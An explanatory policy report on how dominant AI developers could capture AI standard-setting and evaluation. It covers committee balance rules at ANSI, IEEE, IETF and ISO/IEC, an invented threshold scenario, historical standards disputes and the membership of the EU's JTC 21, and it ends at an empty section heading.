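# Keeping AI standard-setting and evaluation evidence independent of dominant developers

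## Who writes AI rules, who supplies the evidence, and how one developer could steer both

Judging whether an AI system is acceptable takes a set of requirements and evidence about how the system behaves. Legislatures, expert committees and the drafters of official codes write the requirements. Government institutes, universities, nonprofit evaluators and companies test the systems. All of them depend on people who understand the newest AI systems, and many of those people work for the companies that build them, or did until recently. A company with enough money, staff and market share can therefore influence both the requirements and the tests. Economists use the term *regulatory capture* when an overseer comes to serve the companies it should constrain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against central government regulation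 of AI, points out that capture need not involve corruption. An official who relies on a company for explanations may come to see the problem as the company does.

### What a standard is and how it gains legal force

*What is a standard*, from the British national standards body BSI, defines a technical standard as "an agreed way of doing something". MSU Libraries' *Standards Research Guide* adds that subject experts reach consensus on a document and a recognised body approves it. The contents vary, and *Consumers and Standards*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), lists requirements with limiting values, test methods, codes of practice, recommendations, and management system standards, which describe how a business runs its own processes.

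Several of the best-known AI standards concern management and procedure. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives three examples. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to establish roles and risk processes for each stage of AI development, ISO/IEC 42005 contains an eight-step method for assessing a system's impact, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the competence of auditors. A company could follow all three and still release a dangerous model, because none of them sets a maximum level of danger.

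Standards are voluntary unless lawmakers write them into a regulation, either by reference or word for word. The ISO publication *private standards* describes how compliance then becomes compulsory. The EU's AI Act takes a softer approach. The European Commission has asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write *harmonised standards*. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who applies it enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard stays voluntary, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) stresses, but a provider who ignores it has to demonstrate compliance some other way, which is usually more work and less certain. The standard is therefore likely to become the normal reading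 of the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the Act relies heavily on standards and codes of practice to turn broad requirements into concrete duties, and that it gives industry a substantial part in shaping both.

An evaluation tests or assesses a particular system or a developer's practices. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem with the US government's AI testing center, to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. A benchmark score has no consequence until somebody writes a rule that sets a limit on it. In a scientific assessment, a panel reads the evidence on a subject, rather than testing a single system, and reports what researchers know. The UN's Independent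 International Scientific Panel on AI does this for AI risk, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites its observation that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

### The bodies and their functions

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the international committee through which national standards bodies write AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European committee that drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government research organisation that studies and tests advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI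 founded in 2023 to work on safety practices. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that builds benchmarks. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own. Other third-party evaluators, such as Apollo Research, test for deception and related behaviour.

The names of these organisations are a poor guide to what they do, so it helps to sort the work by function.

| Function | What comes out of it | Who does it for AI |
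|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Requirements, thresholds, prescribed test methods | Legislatures, SC 42, JTC 21, drafters of codes of practice |
| Curating evidence | Benchmarks, research findings, scientific assessments | MLCommons, universities, the AI Security Institute, the UN panel |
| Applying rules to a system | A finding that a given system does or does not meet a requirement | Auditors, third-party evaluators, developers' own staff |
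| Deciding consequences | Permission, refusal, fines, damages, purchases, insurance terms | Regulators, courts, buyers, insurers |

One organisation can perform several functions. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) counts the EU's AI Office among the "standardisers" when it develops codes of practice, although the office also supervises the companies that sign them. According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US center helps industry develop voluntary standards, leads evaluations of AI capabilities and serves as industry's main point of contact in the government.

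It is sometimes reasonable for one body to both test products and set the standards for them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites as a comparison the US road safety agency, which crashes cars, analyses and publishes the results, and prescribes the national standards. But anyone with enough money can buy a car to test, while a tester who wants to examine an unreleased AI model has to ask its developer for access.

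The most explicit scheme for keeping the functions apart in AI comes from Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is an evaluator that an accredited or public authority has designated to check AI systems against set criteria. The scheme rests on four principles:

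1. Findings are evidence and not verdicts. An IVO reports what it found, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows.
2. Those who set rules do not apply them. Lawmakers define which risks and uses call for an evaluation, standards bodies define what the IVO checks against, and neither conducts evaluations.
3. Those who apply rules do not police themselves. A designation body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, reviews their work and can withdraw their status, while separate bodies certify individual evaluators and settle disputes.
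4. Those who pay for evaluations do not control them. Companies pay, in this design through a mandatory pooled fund, but they cannot choose the evaluator, suppress a finding or make payment depend on the result.

Some of the organisations behind the proposal carry out or promote AI evaluation, and would gain from a law that required more of it. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their scheme do not yet exist. Their principles separate writing a rule from applying it, but barely cover who should supply the evidence the rule-setter relies on. Under the proposal, a standards body may also act as a "validation institution", which tests whether evaluation methods work, so the same committee could choose a method and vouch for it.

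### Seven routes of influence

A *dominant developer* is a company, or a few acting together, whose position lets it steer the outcome of a body's work. It has at least seven ways to do so. It can supply drafting labour and votes. Civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time for committee work, the ITU reports, and *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* reports that corporate representatives make up over half of the committee for the European AI standards. It can spend money, by paying an evaluator or by funding the research that others later cite. It can control access to its models, and Kalkar and colleagues collect reports of developers who limited what evaluators could see and demanded results within very short periods. It has information that outsiders cannot check, such as training data and usage records. It can hire the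 people who test it, and its own former staff can be hired as testers. It can define the question so that some dangers are never tested. And it can threaten to leave a body or found a rival one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already plan a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The evidence for these routes is uneven. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) relays a 2020 finding by Abdalla and Abdalla that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point taken money or employment from big technology companies. The finding does not establish how many research results those ties changed. Similarly, the British AI Security Institute advertises that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their backgrounds are a possible conflict of interest, but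 also a large part of why the institute can do its work.

Influence over what gets evaluated is harder to see, because it leaves no disputed result. Kalkar and colleagues point to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. They object that this leaves out more common harms. Legislators may have their own reasons to start with catastrophes, though, and the fact that several state and federal bills have a similar focus does not show that developers put it there.

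### An invented threshold, from proposal to test result

Suppose a standards committee wants to limit the release of AI models that can break into computer networks. A university group proposes requiring extra safeguards before the sale of any model that takes over a test network in more than 5 per cent of attempts, however long an attempt lasts. The market leader has a model nearly ready that would succeed in about 32 per cent of such attempts.

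The leading developer's delegate first argues that the rule should cover only what a model does alone, because how much it helps a human attacker is harder to measure. The committee agrees, so no test under the rule will detect help to human attackers. The developer then lends the committee two full-time engineers, who write the draft while other members comment in their spare hours. The draft ends each test attempt after two hours. Members ask what success rate is dangerous in practice. Only the developer has records of real attacks with its models, and its summary of those records supports a limit of 20 per cent. Several members hold out for 5 per cent. The developer mentions that it could always follow its own industry group's standard instead, and the committee votes for 20 per cent.

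Next the leader chooses an evaluator and pays it. Its chief tester worked for the leader until last year and may want to go back. The leader grants a week of access, which is enough for 25 attempts. The model takes over the network in 3 of them, or 12 per cent, and the evaluator reports a pass.

Nobody falsified anything, but the same model would have failed by a wide margin under the original proposal. The short access period also made the result imprecise. With 3 successes in 25 attempts, an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 2.5 to 31 per cent, so the test could not distinguish a model comfortably below the 20 per cent limit from one well above it. If the regulator now treats "pass" as permission to sell, the evaluator has in effect made the regulator's decision as well.

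### Expertise against independence

Each step in that story could also be taken for honest reasons. Help to human attackers is harder to measure. A test without a time limit may cost too much to run, and if laboratories stop at different points, their results can't be compared. The leader's records may be the best evidence there is. A committee that excluded developers could easily write a rule that no evaluator can carry out, or one that fits only last year's models. According to ITU, formal standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, which is slow for this technology even when developers take part.

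Governments cannot readily fill the gap. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely know enough to design its criteria, and that developers cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies cannot audit their own accounts. (The paper proposes its own evaluation method as the remedy, so it has a stake in both claims.) *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as the conditions that make capture more likely, which makes it riskier to rely on developers' knowledge. The same conditions also make that knowledge hardest for outsiders to replace.

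Standard-setting and evaluation should use what developers know without letting them make the decisions. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical input on the assignment of evaluators but not vote on who gets the work. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest, but could not pick a replacement. It could also object to a request for information and propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would decide. A standards committee could work similarly, with the leading developer's engineers explaining in writing why they want a two-hour limit while other people draft and vote. Preliminary texts could make it easier for those other people to take part. *advancing ai*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a pilot project called "Zero Drafts" that aims to speed up AI standards and broaden participation in them.

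A developer that can no longer vote on or draft the rules still has its private records and can choose which of them to show. Kalkar and colleagues propose making "insufficient evidence" a valid evaluation result, so that a company cannot pass by withholding access. In the invented case, 3 successes in 25 attempts would be a good candidate for that result.

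## Limits on seats and votes in standards committees

The committee in the invented case never counted how many of its votes the leading developer could rely on, but real standards organisations usually keep some kind of count. A *balance rule* limits the share of a committee's votes that one interest group or company may hold. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces such rules to antitrust law, trade law, public procurement and institutional norms, and reports that "balance" has no generally accepted definition. Organisations differ in whether they count by interest group, person, company or country, so a developer can stay well inside one limit while far exceeding another.

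### What four organisations count

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits US organisations that write standards. It approves their documents as American National Standards only if they have followed its *Essential Requirements*. Under the current edition (ANSI, 2025), anyone with a direct and material interest may take part without undue financial barriers, and nobody has to join an organisation to get a vote. No interest category, individual or organisation may dominate by using "superior leverage, strength, or representation" to shut out fair consideration of other views. Members should come from a balance of interest categories, and the standards organisation must consider at least producers, users and general interest as categories. Anyone harmed by a procedural decision may appeal.

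ANSI also says that no interest category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. These limits are flexible. ANSI describes them as historical criteria and can approve a different formula. A committee that exceeds them has to look for members from other groups, but ANSI does not require it to stop work while it looks. Nobody has to test for dominance until an interested party alleges it in writing. An appellant must prove harm, and normally has to complain first to the organisation that caused it.

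IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, relies on judgement instead of a fixed ceiling. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* prohibit dominance in much the same words as ANSI, and add that a participant with enough leverage to hinder a project's progress also dominates it. The committee overseeing a project must watch for dominance and report any suspicion of it to the Standards Board, which decides. If it finds dominance, the board by default counts the votes of everyone affiliated with the dominating party as a single vote. Under the procedures of IEEE PCIC (2025), the association's petroleum and chemical industry committee, the drafting process "should strive" for balance, but the final ballot must have it.

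An IEEE project uses one of two voting methods. Under the individual method, participants vote based on their own qualifications and experience, regardless of their employer. Under the entity method, companies, agencies and universities each have one vote, and their representatives may vote as the entity instructs. Each representative must declare that no other member knowingly represents the same interests, and that the entity is not knowingly paying anyone else to participate in order to influence the vote.

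Entity voting stops a company from sending twenty employees to cast twenty votes, but it makes participation harder for outsiders. An organisation must be a member of the IEEE Standards Association to vote, and non-members cannot obtain the drafts. Under the individual method, ordinary participants pay no membership fee. Entity voting also treats two companies as separate unless one owns more than half of the other's shares or can appoint more than half of its board. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, without taking a majority. Each of the five could therefore claim its own vote, unless the declaration about shared interests prevented it.

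Working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, decide on standards by rough consensus rather than formal votes. This gives a lot of power to the leaders who judge whether consensus exists. A nominating committee with ten voting members chooses candidates for many of those posts. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (RFC 8713, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood) requires the committee's chair to draw the ten at random from a pool of volunteers and skip anyone with the same primary affiliation as two members already selected.

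In *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, Duke (2023), who works at Google, calculated how many volunteers an attacker would need to capture this committee, assuming 300 legitimate volunteers. Without the cap, a single attacker would need 365 volunteers, about 55 per cent of the enlarged pool, for an even chance of getting six of the ten seats. With the cap, no organisation can get more than two seats, so at least three would have to conspire, and Duke estimates that they would need 771 volunteers. The 771 figure is best treated as rough, because it depends on how one models the draw.

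Duke also lists ways to get around the cap, including cooperating with like-minded organisations, paying members of other organisations, and giving false affiliations. Members can also change employers after the draw. A member who moves to a company that already has two people on the committee keeps the seat, because Kucherawy and colleagues rule out recall for a change of affiliation. Knodel (2026), in a proposal about gender representation on the committee, says the cap covers only one form of imbalance.

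The shared Directives of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, give each country one vote in joint committees and their subcommittees (ISO/IEC, 2026). Countries that take an active part are called P-members (participating members). A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Companies have no vote and work through national standards bodies, which are responsible for taking account of all relevant interests at home. A multinational can have staff in twenty national committees, and ISO and the IEC will still count those countries' votes as twenty independent opinions.

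### A 24-seat committee under three counts

Suppose the committee setting limits on network attacks has 24 seats and follows ANSI's one-third criterion, so no category may hold more than 8 seats. If it also uses ANSI's example voting rule, a majority of members must return a vote, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. When all 24 members vote yes or no, a draft needs 16 yes votes to pass.

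Under the ceiling and the voting rule, eight producers who vote against a draft cannot block it if the other 16 members all support it, since 16 of 24 is exactly two-thirds. But they can block it if one member from another category also votes against it, which leaves 15 of 24 in favour (62.5 per cent), or abstains, which leaves 15 of 23 (65.2 per cent).

The leading developer might have three employees on the committee, along with six members it pays to take part and two customers whose products depend on its models.

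| Category | Seats | Leader's employees | Paid by leader to take part | Dependent customers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Users | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Testing laboratories | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| General interest | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 13 |

The committee complies when seats are counted by category, because producers hold 8 of the 24. The leading developer looks weak when seats are counted by employer, with 3, or 12.5 per cent. A cap of two per employer, as in the IETF, would remove one of those seats. But the developer has 9 seats, or 37.5 per cent, when they are counted by source of funds, which is enough to block any draft. It has 11 with the two customers. If the five other developers also support its draft, it has 16 and can pass the draft even if every remaining member votes against it.

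ANSI's rules would catch much of this if everyone disclosed honestly. They classify members, including consultants, by the interests of the employer or sponsor they represent, and require members to disclose outside funding so that the organisation can check their category. Moving the six paid members into the producer category would raise it to 14 seats, far above the ceiling. But ANSI defines a sponsor as an organisation that funds someone's participation specifically. A consultant with a general retainer from the leader, or a professor with a research grant from it, could argue that the leader is not their sponsor. IEEE's remedy has a similar limit, since it treats people as affiliated with those who support their participation in a particular standards activity. Where it does apply, merging nine votes into one would leave this committee with 16 votes, only one of them the leader's.

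Counting by source of funds comes closest to measuring influence, but it requires private information and a decision about which money matters. Judging by Abdalla and Abdalla's finding, a rule that counted every past grant or job would put most computer science faculty in the industry category. A workable rule would count current payments for committee work and current contracts above a set size, and would publish smaller ties without counting them.

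### Four disputes

In the earliest of the four disputes, a company influenced a standards body without a committee vote. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982, concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, and Hydrolevel had won a major customer from it with a version that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the society's boiler code. He and the chairman helped to prepare a letter in which McDonnell & Miller asked the society about time delays. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote a reply on the society's behalf implying that devices with a time delay were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

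The Court held the society liable under antitrust law because the two men had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had neither approved their scheme nor gained from it. The ruling gave standards organisations a financial reason to supervise the volunteers who speak for them. A limit on seats would not have protected Hydrolevel, because the scheme needed only two people and one letter.

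*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on a standard. The National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many US governments adopt as law, was considering whether to allow plastic conduit. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife, and the steel group spent more than $100,000 on memberships and attendance. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, whose subsidiary made plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

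Allied Tube argued that it was in effect petitioning governments, which US law protects. The Supreme Court rejected that defence and left a jury's award against the company in place. A company that follows all of a standards body's rules can therefore still be liable for how it uses them. But the remedy came eight years after the vote, and in Hydrolevel's case about eleven years after the letter, by which time an AI model would be long obsolete.

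IEEE had to enforce its dominance rule in the working group for 802.20, a mobile broadband standard. According to Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard*, Qualcomm at first helped slow the group down because it saw the technology of a smaller company, Flarion, as a threat. Qualcomm then bought Flarion and pushed for a standard by the end of 2006. The publication estimated that Qualcomm held between two-thirds and three-quarters of the votes.

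The chronology in Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale* (2006) begins with Qualcomm's proposal in October 2005. By January the group had narrowed its choice to a joint proposal from Qualcomm and Kyocera, and an Intel engineer had alleged that 20 or more consultants appeared to be voting improperly as a bloc. The joint proposal won majorities in March and again in May. Intel and Motorola appealed, arguing that the group had barely considered their drafts. IT World Canada reported that the working group's chairman, supposedly an independent consultant, then disclosed that he consulted for Qualcomm.

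On 8 June 2006 the Standards Board suspended the group until 1 October, as its chair explained in a memo to participants (Mills 2006, *Status of 802.20*). In a call for evidence, IEEE (2006) cited four pending appeals, a lack of transparency and possible dominance. The board adopted a reorganisation plan in September. The plan replaced all of the group's officers and set up new balloting committees, according to Converge Digest, and TMCnet reported that it also tightened the disclosure of affiliations. Replacing the officers did not change who had a vote, however. The decisive reform was a change in the voting rules, which O'Reilly's *IEEE 802.20 Mobile-Fi* dates to 17 July 2007. Members had previously voted as individuals regardless of their employer, but from then on each entity had one vote (Murph 2007).

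IEEE took thirteen months to get from the suspension to the new voting rule. The group finished a standard in 2008, but the industry built its networks on other technologies. Intel, one of the complainants, was promoting a competing technology, Mobile WiMAX, and gained from any delay. A dominance rule needs a quick decision-maker, because a rival can use a complaint to slow down even a good standard.

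The ISO votes on Microsoft's OOXML document format tested country voting. Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted the format to ISO and IEC's joint technical committee on a fast track, which let a finished standard skip the usual drafting stages. National bodies had five months to judge a text of about 6,000 pages. In the ballot that closed in September 2007, 53 per cent of P-members' votes were in favour, short of the required two-thirds, and 26 per cent of all votes were against, just over the permitted quarter. After a meeting in February 2008 to settle comments, countries could change their votes. The format then became an international standard, with 75 per cent of P-members' votes in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against.

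Critics focused on events inside the national bodies. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support in connection with joining, and the company acknowledged this and called it a mistake. The Swedish institute annulled the result because one company had voted more than once. The late recruitment alone would not have justified annulment. Several other countries became P-members shortly before the ballot. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals. These events do not prove that recruitment decided the final result, since many countries changed their votes after Ecma proposed changes to the text.

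The fast track lasted until 2026. Rossi (2026) told ISO's members in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that a new adoption process would replace it. An international standard still needs two-thirds of P-members' votes in favor and no more than one-quarter of all votes against, and a country can still become a P-member at any time. ISO and IEC downgrade P-members that miss a ballot or stay inactive and then fail to respond to a reminder, but a country that joined for one vote would be downgraded only after that vote.

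### The work before the vote

By the time a committee votes, somebody has chosen the subject, written the text and decided which objections to pursue. In ISO and IEC, whoever proposes a new standard nominates the project leader and should make every effort to supply a first draft. A company cannot make a proposal itself, but it can write one for a national body to submit. The project then needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting and, in a large committee, experts from at least five countries. ISO and IEC cancel projects that do not reach the approval stage within 36 months, though the deadline may be extended once by up to a year. This time limit gives committees a strong reason to welcome a company that can spare two full-time engineers.

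The experts meet in a working group run by a convenor, where they act in a personal capacity and proceed by consensus. A committee may limit how many experts each country sends. The Directives do not limit how many can come from one employer, so ten people from one company could join through ten countries. When the group's draft reaches the committee, the chair consults the committee's secretary and, if necessary, the project leader, then judges whether there is consensus. Opponents have a right to a hearing but no veto, and the committee's leaders decide whether the opposition comes from an important enough part of the interests concerned. Nobody can change the technical content in the final ballot, so a country that objects only to the two-hour limit on test attempts has to reject the whole standard or accept the limit and wait for the next review.

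Standards organisations have tried several remedies for this, and disclosure is the most developed. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires the minutes of every working group meeting to list the participants and their affiliations. Participants must also name the ultimate parent company when its ownership may matter or when the overseeing committee asks. Anyone who conceals an affiliation or gives a materially false one loses voting rights, even if a confidentiality agreement prevents them from disclosing it. These rules are strong, but in the 802.20 case the chairman's tie to Qualcomm came out only after competitors complained. Disclosure also does not provide anyone else to write the draft.

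Rotation applies mainly to chairs. In ISO and IEC committees, a chair can serve for up to nine years in total, has no vote and cannot also be a national delegate. The limit applies to the person, so a colleague from the same employer could take over. Convenors, who work more closely on the text, serve terms of up to three years with no limit on reappointment. Under the 2026 rules, a committee must call for nominations before each appointment, but Rossi notes that no ballot is needed if only one candidate stands. There will often be only one when the job takes months of work that few employers will fund.

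Paying public-interest experts deals more directly with the cost of taking part, which *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* describes as often prohibitive. The EU subsidises organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms in European standardisation, although these organisations do not vote on the standards. ISO and IEC offer a similar non-voting role without funding. A non-profit membership organisation with "category A" liaison status can propose new work, and its experts can lead projects or convene working groups. These rights may be worth more to a consumer group than one vote in 24. The group would still have to find engineers who know how to test an AI model and pay them for several years. Industry consortia can also seek liaison status.

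A cheaper measure is to separate the editing of a standard from the debate over its content. IEEE's entity groups may employ up to two non-voting people for technical editing and administration if they make no technical contributions. In 2026, ISO and IEC introduced an optional project editor who must follow the group's instructions. If an outside fund paid for these editors, a committee could accept written proposals from the leading developer without letting its staff control each revision. The developer would still have the advantage of knowing more about its own models than the other participants do.

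### What applies to AI committees now

SC 42 is a subcommittee of a joint ISO and IEC committee, so the new Directives have governed its work since 5 October 2026. Each country has one vote, the two approval thresholds apply, and its chair can serve at most nine years. ANSI's one-third ceiling does not apply to SC 42's ballots. ANSI's rules can apply later, if an accredited US organisation adopts an SC 42 standard as an American National Standard, but by then the international text is complete.

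IEEE's bylaws cover all of its standards projects, so an AI working group has to record affiliations, and the Standards Board can merge votes if it finds dominance. When IEEE approves a project, it decides whether people or entities vote in the final ballot. Every draft has to state which, so an outsider with a copy can check. The IETF's cap applies only to its nominating committee, and the European committee JTC 21 works under CEN and CENELEC's rules.

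Neither SC 42 nor IEEE has a fixed limit on how many experts one developer may fund, but IEEE can act on a complaint by merging votes. In SC 42, national bodies make the equivalent decision. Any of them could cap one company's share of its national AI committee, including consultants the company pays, without waiting for ISO to change its rules.

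## Two European methods: the standards committee and the independently chaired code

National bodies also hold the votes on European standards, which can change a company's legal position in a way that SC 42's standards cannot. The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and the EU has used two methods to fill in the detail. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help to run power grids, the European Commission asked standards organisations to write harmonised standards. For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, it appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Developers' employees can draft the standards themselves, but they could only comment and argue over the code.

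### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The European Union (2012) set out the basic procedure in Regulation 1025/2012. For the AI Act it runs as follows:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which may accept or refuse. It asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced that request in 2025 to match the final law.
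2. A technical committee writes the drafts. CEN and CENELEC had set up JTC 21 for AI in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who divide into working groups.
3. National bodies put each finished draft out for public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through them, and vote on it. Larger countries' votes count for more. A separate formal vote on the revised text normally follows.
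4. The Commission assesses whether the standard answers the request and covers the legal requirements it is meant to cover.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission starts reviewing the drafts long before the fourth step. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its officials observe JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law to the experts but neither vote nor draft. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which covers, for instance, whether tests are reproducible and whether the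 wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. The officials found problems with the level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

The Commission hired the consultancy EY to assess drafts of earlier standards. EY works for several technology companies and has people on JTC 21, and the Commission has confirmed that EY will not assess the AI standards. Using officials instead removes that conflict of interest but does not give them power over the text. Under this procedure, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard but cannot write a better one, and every refusal leaves companies without a standard for longer.

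### Who votes and who only attends

Companies can join ETSI directly and vote. But under a 2022 amendment to the regulation, only representatives of national standards bodies may make the most important decisions about standards the Commission has requested: whether to accept the request, whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. According to EUbusiness, the Commission reasoned that national bodies are best placed to consult all interests in a balanced way.

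How well this works depends on who sits on each country's *mirror committee*, the national group that decides how the country will vote. In *Bias baked in* (January 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, examined three committees that publish their membership. It found that industry made up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4 per cent. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, and 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 listed members came from industry.

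Employees of Microsoft regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to the same investigation. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the mirror committee has agreed, but the committee's most active members have the most to say in the discussion that produces it. An official in one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A veteran expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries raised similar points and all turned out to have the same line manager. These are anonymous recollections, and without attendance records outsiders cannot tell how common such meetings are.

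The EU subsidises non-voting organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. Together they receive roughly €4.2 million a year for all subjects, not only AI. Small Business Standards (SBS) convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and as convenor it judges when the experts have reached consensus. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation ECOS mostly observes.

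An expert from another non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to documents. Such organisations cannot vote against the draft later, so persuading the working group matters even more for them than for a company.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for one. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people described, by themselves or others, as taking part. It found 143 people, including a few from conference profiles and similar material.

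| Affiliation | People | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had one person each, and nearly a quarter worked for US firms. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each and Amazon had two. Euronews (2025) reported at least three Google representatives, which matches the investigation only if that figure includes two people who had recently left the company.

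The sample is incomplete because some members do not mention JTC 21 online, and the investigators could not confirm every claim of membership. Consultants may be overrepresented, since they can win clients by advertising their committee work and civil servants cannot, though the investigators saw no reason to expect a bias. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the number of registered experts as more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the search missed at least 57 people. Companies and consultancies could then have held between 39 per cent of the places, if none of the 57 came from either group, and 68 per cent, if all did.

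The Commission did not dispute at that time that industry held the majority. It called this a "functional feature" of technical standards, and said that civil society was much better represented than in other areas of product safety. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group had sent out in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the Commission did not say in its reply how many people had answered.

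Both majorities could be real. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, companies would have had 38 per cent of the places and everyone else 62. The dispute may be largely about consultants, who do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Deloitte and EY each have several people on the committee. Neither count separates consultants who advise a hospital from those on retainer from Microsoft.

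Neither count measures how much each person did. A dispute over quality management better shows how influence works in practice, although most of the account comes from one anonymous expert active in both JTC 21 and SC 42. Large US companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard, to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. By then, the argument had delayed the work by more than a year.

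The Commission sided with the objectors on the central point. It ruled the international standard unsuitable because "risk" in it means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The companies still had the advantage of starting from their own text, and more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to international ones. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that the companies wanted the delay itself, but offered no proof of intent.

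### The Ombudsman's inquiry

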